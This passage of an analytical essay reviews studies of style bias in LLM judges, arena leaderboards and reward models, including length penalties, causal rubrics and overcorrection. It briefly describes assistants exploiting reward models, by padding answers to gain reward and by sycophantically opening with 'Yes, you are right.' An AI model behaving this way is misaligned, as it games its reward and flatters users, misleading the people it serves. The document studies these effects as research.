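Ji and colleagues measure style bias as the average absolute difference between the scores of a restyled idea and a simple paraphrase. (Their formula also subtracts the plain version's score from both, but this cancels out.) DeepSeek-V3 wrote both texts, so the comparison has the same advantage as RATE. But because the differences are absolute values, random variation in the scores counts as bias.

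Across four general-purpose judges, the average difference was 0.57 points. Clarity scores changed the most, by 1.19 points, and it seems wrong to call all of that bias. A verbose or grandiose version may well be less clear than a paraphrase, and if so, a good judge should give it a lower clarity score. If the five criteria count equally, the average difference for the other four is about 0.41 points.

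The judges gave the idea with better substance a higher score only 50% of the time. Ties count as failures, so this doesn't mean they were guessing. OpenReviewer, a model trained to review papers, had a style bias of only 0.08 when Ji and colleagues also gave it abstracts from the idea's field, but it never gave the better idea a higher score. A judge that gives almost everything the same score will look unbiased on the style-bias measure.

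Two annotators checked whether 240 of the rewrites had kept the original substance and found that 92.5% had. (The text of the paper gives 93.1% of 320.) The share was 97.5% for paraphrases, 92.5% for verbose versions and 87.5% for versions that combined a grand vision with claims of novelty and practical value. With 40 rewrites per style, the gap between the highest and lowest shares is only four rewrites, so it may be due to chance. Still, one would expect a heavier rewrite to change more of the content, and the instruction for the verbose version asked for "additional detail", which is hard to add without adding substance.

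Some of the measured style bias could therefore be a response to changed content. Ji and colleagues could check this by recalculating the bias using only the rewrites the annotators approved.

### Abstracts with fashionable words

In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) held length nearly constant and varied word choice to see whether human feedback might explain why language models overuse certain words. They first found that a version of Llama trained on preferences used words such as "nuanced" and "underscore" far more often than a version that wasn't.

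They then reduced 50 medical abstracts to keywords and had Llama write 500 abstracts from each set. They kept those of 90 to 110 words and discarded any with notorious words such as "delve", which might have put readers off. For each set of keywords, they paired the abstract containing the largest number of favoured words with the one containing the fewest. They gave the 30 pairs with the largest differences, matched for length, to 400 people recruited from countries where companies often hire annotators. After excluding inattentive participants, they had 4,039 choices.

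People chose the abstract with more of the favoured words 52.4% of the time. Juzek and Ward report that this differs significantly from an even split, but their test treats every choice as independent, even though each person judged up to 20 pairs. They also fitted a regression that allows for differences between people and between pairs, but its reported test compares the 52.4% with zero rather than with 50%. That test implies a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 49% to 56%, so an even split is still possible.

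The pairs may also differ in content. Llama wrote each abstract separately from a list of keywords, so two abstracts on the same study could report different details. Juzek and Ward inspected the pairs for other differences in language and found no clear pattern, but they don't report a fact-by-fact comparison. Replacing individual words in a single abstract would keep the details the same, though "nuanced" and its replacement might still differ slightly in meaning.

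### Numbers and names

Features are much easier to separate when there is hardly any text. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked language models which of two numbers or two first names they preferred. They used 50 wordings of the question and presented each pair in both orders. Models tended to choose larger numbers and names that were popular for babies in 2020.

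The features are correlated, as they are in answers to prompts. Larger numbers tend to have larger digit sums, so a model that chooses 899 over 102 could be responding to either feature. Blumer and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to separate the effects, much as Arena does for style. They then tested it on minimal pairs, which differ in one feature and are as similar as possible in the others. For example, 321 and 501 differ in size, but both are odd, neither is prime, and the digits of each add up to 6.

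The regression predicted the win rates in the minimal pairs well. The correlation between predicted and actual win rates was 0.941 for numbers and 0.884 for names, and the average errors were 5.1 and 7.8 percentage points. This is good evidence that a regression on ordinary comparisons can recover causal effects in some settings.

But these settings are unusually favourable. A program can calculate a number's size, digit sum and divisibility exactly, and there is no hidden content behind them. To change one feature, an experimenter can choose another number from a list, without needing a language model to edit anything. Names are a little harder because no feature list fully captures their associations, which may be why the predictions for names were less accurate. In prose, the usual style features don't measure how much information an answer contains, which is why the regression in Case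 1 made the better model look worse.

Even the small errors of 5 to 8 points for numbers and names would matter on a leaderboard, because they could be as large as the whole effect of length in Arena's regression.

### A randomised trial of presentation

For bold text, an arena could run a convincing experiment like the one LMSYS planned and Zilinskas and colleagues called for. After both models have answered, the site selects one answer that contains bold text and flips a coin to decide whether to show it as written or with the bold removed and every word left in place. The other answer stays the same, and the site places the two on the left and right at random, as Juzek and Ward did. The difference in the selected answer's win rate with and without bold is the effect of its bold text on votes.

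The site should change the style after the models have answered, because a model told to avoid bold text might also change what it says. The coin flip also rules out hidden common causes, since neither the prompt nor the answer affects how the coin lands.

Suppose removing the bold lowers an answer's win rate from 53% to 50%. The site would need about 4,350 votes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this drop, or more if the same people vote repeatedly. That is a small fraction of the votes Zilinskas and colleagues analysed.

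The site could also run comparisons with bold removed from both answers. Their win rates would directly measure each model's controlled direct effect with no bold text. Analysts could then check whether a style-control regression predicts those win rates, as Blumer and colleagues did with numbers.

Another group of voters could see the same amount of bold on randomly chosen phrases. If random bolding won as many votes as the model's own, voters would seem to be rewarding the look of bold text. If it won fewer, the placement must matter. The researchers could also test whether the bolding helps people by asking a separate group a question that the answer addresses, such as whether someone taking a cold remedy should also take paracetamol. More correct replies with the model's bolding would be evidence that it helps.

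Juzek and Ward excluded almost half of their participants, mostly for failing attention checks. Excluding inattentive voters from an arena trial could be misleading because they may rely most on bold text. Their votes count on the real leaderboard, so the main analysis should include them.

Other attributes are harder to isolate:

| Attribute | Possible edit | What else may change |
|---|---|---|
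| Bold text | Remove the bold and keep the words | No wording |
| Headers | Show them as ordinary lines of text | No wording |
| Lists | Turn the items into a paragraph | Connecting words and sentence structure |
| Length | Add or remove text | Facts, words per fact, or both |
| Clarity | Rewrite the answer | Wording, order, examples and detail |

Even bold text is cleaner to remove than to add, because someone adding it has to choose which words to emphasize. A trial that only removes bold therefore measures its effect only on answers that already had it.

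Researchers could study length by running separate trials, one that adds padding to answers and one that adds facts. People would check the edited answers, and the researchers would report the results separately as the effects of padding and of added facts. Neither trial would isolate the effect of length, but together they would show how much voters reward padding and how much they reward information.

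Clarity is even harder to change separately from content, because it describes how easily a reader understands the text, and there is no single feature to edit. One writer might make an answer clearer by cutting a digression, and another by adding an example. A trial could show that people prefer the edited answer, but it would measure the effect of those particular edits, and another editor's changes might have a different effect.

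## Training reward models to ignore style

A style-controlled leaderboard does not change the votes, and anyone who dislikes the adjustment can use the raw ranking instead. Making the same adjustment in a reward model has larger consequences, because the assistant then learns to write whatever that model scores highly. If headings help readers but don't affect the reward, training gives the assistant no incentive to use them.

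Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, supply a definition of ignoring an attribute. Let X be a text, Z the attribute that should not matter, and X(z) the text as it would have been with the attribute set to z. A scoring function f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′

A reward model that is invariant to length would give an answer the same score if the answer had been longer or shorter. Whether that is desirable depends on what else would have changed with the length. In one of Veitch and colleagues' examples, a very enthusiastic customer writes a longer and more detailed product review, which helps other shoppers more. A score that is invariant to enthusiasm has to ignore the extra detail. Veitch and colleagues say that each analyst must judge whether a score's dependence on something like enthusiasm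 is spurious for the purpose at hand.

### A zero built into the data

Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, simulates a world in which length really is spurious. A hidden variable, user engagement, raises both the quality of an answer's content C and its length L. Preference depends only on content:

Y = 2C + noise

The reward model measures length exactly but content only noisily. An ordinary regression gives length a weight of about 0.53 because, as in Case 1, length predicts content that the noisy measure misses. An assistant could exploit this by padding its answers, since each extra unit of length would raise its reward by about 0.53 without making anyone like the answer more.

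Fokoué's causal reward model gives length a weight of about zero. This is correct, because the equation for the preference (Y) does not contain length (L), and length has no influence on content. But the method doesn't seem to estimate this weight. As Fokoué describes it, the method subtracts whatever length predicts from both the content measure and the preference, then relates the two remainders to each other, which estimates only the weight of content.

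A small change to the simulation reverses the conclusion. Suppose length comes first and each extra unit of length adds half a unit of content, as in Case 2. People then like an answer one unit more for each extra unit of length. A reward that is invariant to length cannot reflect this gain, so removing the effect of length is wrong by construction.

### Penalising dependence on length

Nobody can observe the same answer at two natural lengths, so developers enforce a condition that they can check in ordinary data. Veitch and colleagues show that, depending on how the data arose, a score that is invariant to a style feature Z, such as length, must be independent of Z either overall or among cases with the same label. These two conditions are generally incompatible, and imposing the wrong one "may throw away more information than is required".

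Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, turn this into a training objective for reward models. They sort answers into bins by length and train the network to minimise

−log logistic(r_chosen − r_rejected) + λ × Σ MMD(P_m, P_m′)

The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry objective. In the second, P_m is the distribution of rewards in length bin m, and MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) measures how far apart two distributions are. The sum covers all pairs of bins, so this term penalizes the network whenever long and short answers have different reward distributions. The coefficient λ sets the strength of the penalty.

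This unconditional penalty can penalize a reward model that already ignores length. For example, a model might give 1 to answers with the caveat about cold remedies and 0 to all others. If 80% of long answers and 20% of short ones include the caveat, their average rewards are 0.8 and 0.2, and training will push the two averages together. Wang and colleagues' causal diagram excludes this case because it assumes that anything about an answer that length does not affect is also independent of length. That assumption fails when writers use more words because they have more to say.

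Wang and colleagues also test a conditional version, which applies the penalty separately among chosen answers and among rejected ones. This preserves the difference in scores between chosen and rejected answers, so long answers can score higher on average if people choose them more often. But it does not preserve differences within either group. A chosen answer with ten useful facts will usually be longer than one with three, so the penalty still discourages a higher score for it. The conditional version also takes people's choices as given, so if people choose padded answers, padding can still raise the reward.

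In an experiment on sycophancy, Wang and colleagues put "Yes, you are right." in front of the chosen answer 80% of the time and in front of the rejected answer 20% of the time. A reward model that matched the choices perfectly would therefore give higher average rewards to answers with the phrase. The unconditional penalty discourages such a model, but the conditional one does not. They then trained assistants with each reward model and measured the share of test prompts for which all 50 sampled answers contained the phrase. It was 92.67% with an ordinary reward model, 62.64% with the unconditional penalty and 19.78% with the conditional one.

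Even here, the phrase may not be spurious. The user in the prompt template suggests the correct answer, so an assistant that agrees is telling the truth. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they use "true" causality to mean what the user believes to be true.

To test length bias, Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B on the Alpaca dataset. Both versions of their method produced assistants that did better against the starting model than one trained using an ordinary reward model with an explicit length penalty. Stronger regularisation also made the reward model rank shorter answers higher. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a reduction in length bias, but the same shift would occur if the regularisation had removed credit for useful content.

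Their experiments on sentiment are easier to interpret because each review has a correct label. They altered three review datasets so that positive reviews were always linked to one concept, such as food. The table averages their results over three concepts per dataset. Accuracy is measured on reviews that mention the concept, and bias is how much the mention shifts the predicted sentiment in either direction.

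| Reviews | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: unconditional | Accuracy: conditional | Bias: ordinary | Bias: unconditional | Bias: conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 70.1% | 97.7% | 98.6% | 13.9 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| IMDB | 73.9% | 88.0% | 57.6% | 18.2 | 11.7 | 6.2 |
| Amazon shoes | 67.0% | 65.3% | 82.4% | 9.9 | 2.3 | 1.8 |

The conditional version reduces bias the most on all three datasets. But on IMDB it lowers accuracy by 16 points, to not much better than chance, while the unconditional version raises accuracy by 14 points. A developer who looked only at bias would choose the less accurate model there. Open-ended answers usually have no correct label that would let the developer notice this mistake.

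### Letting a language model choose what counts

Wang and colleagues' method needs someone to name the attribute that the reward should ignore. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, propose a method called Crome that instead names the attributes that should count. A language model, which they call an oracle, lists the attributes that determine quality, such as factuality and relevance. Everything else is spurious by default, and Srivastava and colleagues give length and formatting as examples. The procedure is:

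1. Ask the oracle which attributes matter.
2. Have a language model rewrite answers to make one of these attributes better or worse. Label the improved version as better than the original, and the original as better than the degraded version.
3. Take pairs of answers, including the rewritten ones, attach an unrelated question to each pair, and label the two answers as tied.
4. Keep the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about.
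5. Train a reward model on the original and new pairs together.

For a tied pair whose rewards differ by d, the intended loss is

−½ [log logistic(d) + log logistic(−d)]

This is 0.69 when the rewards are equal and 1.13 when they differ by 2, so training pulls them together. (The published formula has an extra minus sign, which would push them apart.)

Suppose both fever answers are paired with a question about repairing a bicycle. Neither helps, so a reward model that still scores the 300-word answer higher must be responding to something other than how well it answers the question. Labeling the pair a tie is reasonable whatever causal role style plays. The reward model can still learn to reward headings in relevant answers if the original preferences support that. Using unrelated questions therefore seems a safer way to train a reward model to ignore style than penalizing length.

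They also avoid accidental changes to content, a risk with the paraphrases that Srivastava and colleagues tested as an alternative. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that causal and spurious attributes can affect each other, but their theoretical guarantee assumes that causal attributes do not affect spurious ones. That assumption fails when an answer is longer because it is more complete.

The oracle has more influence in step 2. If it lists completeness as a cause of quality, the improved answers will tend to be longer, and the reward model will learn to give higher scores for at least some of the added length. If it leaves out clarity, no rewrite will be designed to train the model to score clear answers higher.

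Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with an ordinary reward model and with RRM, an earlier method that also adds training pairs. The table shows the RewardBench accuracy of Bradley–Terry reward models built on Gemma-2-9B. RewardBench tests whether a model gives the better of two answers a higher score.

| Category | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.26% | 97.21% | 96.28% |
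| Chat-Hard | 58.85% | 69.15% | 65.83% |
| Safety | 69.30% | 73.13% | 84.05% |
| Reasoning | 91.17% | 94.35% | 95.70% |
| Average | 79.14% | 83.46% | 85.46% |

They repeated this with two other base models, and with reward models that compare two answers directly. Crome's average was higher than RRM's in all six comparisons, by 1.1 to 5.5 points, with large gains in safety. In the Chat category, Crome scored below the ordinary reward model all six times, by 0.3 to 1.5 points. These drops are small, but presentation probably matters most to readers in chat.

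Crome was also better than the alternatives on 21 of 23 transformations in reWordBench, which makes changes such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. When Crome and the ordinary reward model each picked the best of 32 answers, GPT-4 preferred Crome's pick 45% of the time and the ordinary model's 22% of the time, with ties in the rest. GPT-4 may have its own stylistic preferences, so this is weaker evidence than human votes would be.

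### Reward models that overcorrect

Bharadwaj and colleagues also trained reward models on rewrites and could compare the results with human verdicts. When neither answer in a training pair had a feature such as a list, they had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer and left the label unchanged. The added feature therefore always appears in the rejected answer, so the reward model learns to penalize it whether or not people dislike it.

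After the extra training, the reward models disagreed with most human raters on an average of 32.5% of test pairs, down from 39.4%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute both increases to overcorrection. Before the training, the reward models had favoured lists about as often as people did, and sycophantic answers less often. Average RewardBench scores hardly changed, so a developer relying on that benchmark would have missed the problem.

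The length correction can also overshoot. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Three were second-generation Skywork models, one came from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and one was an older model based on DeBERTa. For each problem, Llama-3.1-8B produced a concise correct answer, an incorrect answer of similar length and a verbose version of the correct answer, averaging 171, 184 and 477 words respectively.

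They then measured how often each reward model preferred the correct answer to the incorrect one. If length has no influence, this rate should be the same for concise and verbose correct answers. The DeBERTa model did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise, but usually preferred the correct answer when it was verbose. Several newer models instead more often preferred a concise incorrect answer to a verbose correct one.

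Fein and colleagues note that developers had curated the newer models' training data to remove a preference for verbosity, and conclude that such efforts can introduce the opposite bias. The comparison doesn't establish that cause, because the newer models also differ from the DeBERTa model in other ways. Choosing a wrong answer because the right one is long-winded is hard to defend, though a reader might reasonably dislike a 477-word solution to a school problem. NCSOFT's reward model may be another example of overcorrection, since it gave lower rewards to complex answers after being corrected for several biases.

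Fein and colleagues also tested a fix that needs no retraining. They averaged a reward model's internal activations over verbose correct answers and over concise ones, and treated the difference as the direction that represents verbosity. Removing that component from each answer's activations narrowed the gaps on GSM8K and lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

On RewardBench 2, the repair reduced the DeBERTa model's correlation between reward and length from 0.611 to 0.067. For Skywork's Llama model, one of those that overcorrected, the correlation rose from 0.267 to 0.305. This model gave longer answers higher rewards overall, even though it penalised verbosity when correctness was held fixed. A developer who saw only the positive correlation might add a length penalty and make the overcorrection worse. Wang and colleagues' unconditional penalty would also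 tend to worsen it.

### When the correction leaves nothing

*Style over Substance: A Shortcut Audit of Emotion-Description Preference Evaluation* (Yang et al., 2026) examines EmoPrefer, a benchmark in which people watch a video clip and choose the more accurate of two AI-written descriptions of the emotions in it. A logistic regression given only the descriptions' lengths and which models had written them scored 65.8 at predicting these choices, on a scale where guessing gives about 50. A seven-billion-parameter model given the video, sound and text scored 66.8.

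To look for a signal beyond style, Yang and colleagues trained a text-based reward model with three parts, for content, length and the usual win rate of the model that wrote the answer. They penalised correlation between the content part and either length or win rate, then discarded the other two parts. The content part scored 50.5, compared with 61.3 for the same design without the penalty.

Perhaps the reward model had learned nothing about content, but Yang and colleagues note that their procedure might also remove legitimate signals of quality that vary with style. A version of the reward model with access to the video and sound scored 46.2, below chance. It scored 58.4 on pairs where people had preferred the description from the less successful model, so it seems to have learned to give lower scores to descriptions from more successful models.

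The writing models' win rates ranged from 32% to 79%. Some may win more often because they describe emotions more accurately, and a reward uncorrelated with their win rates cannot reflect that advantage. Leaderboards would use the same win rates to measure quality.
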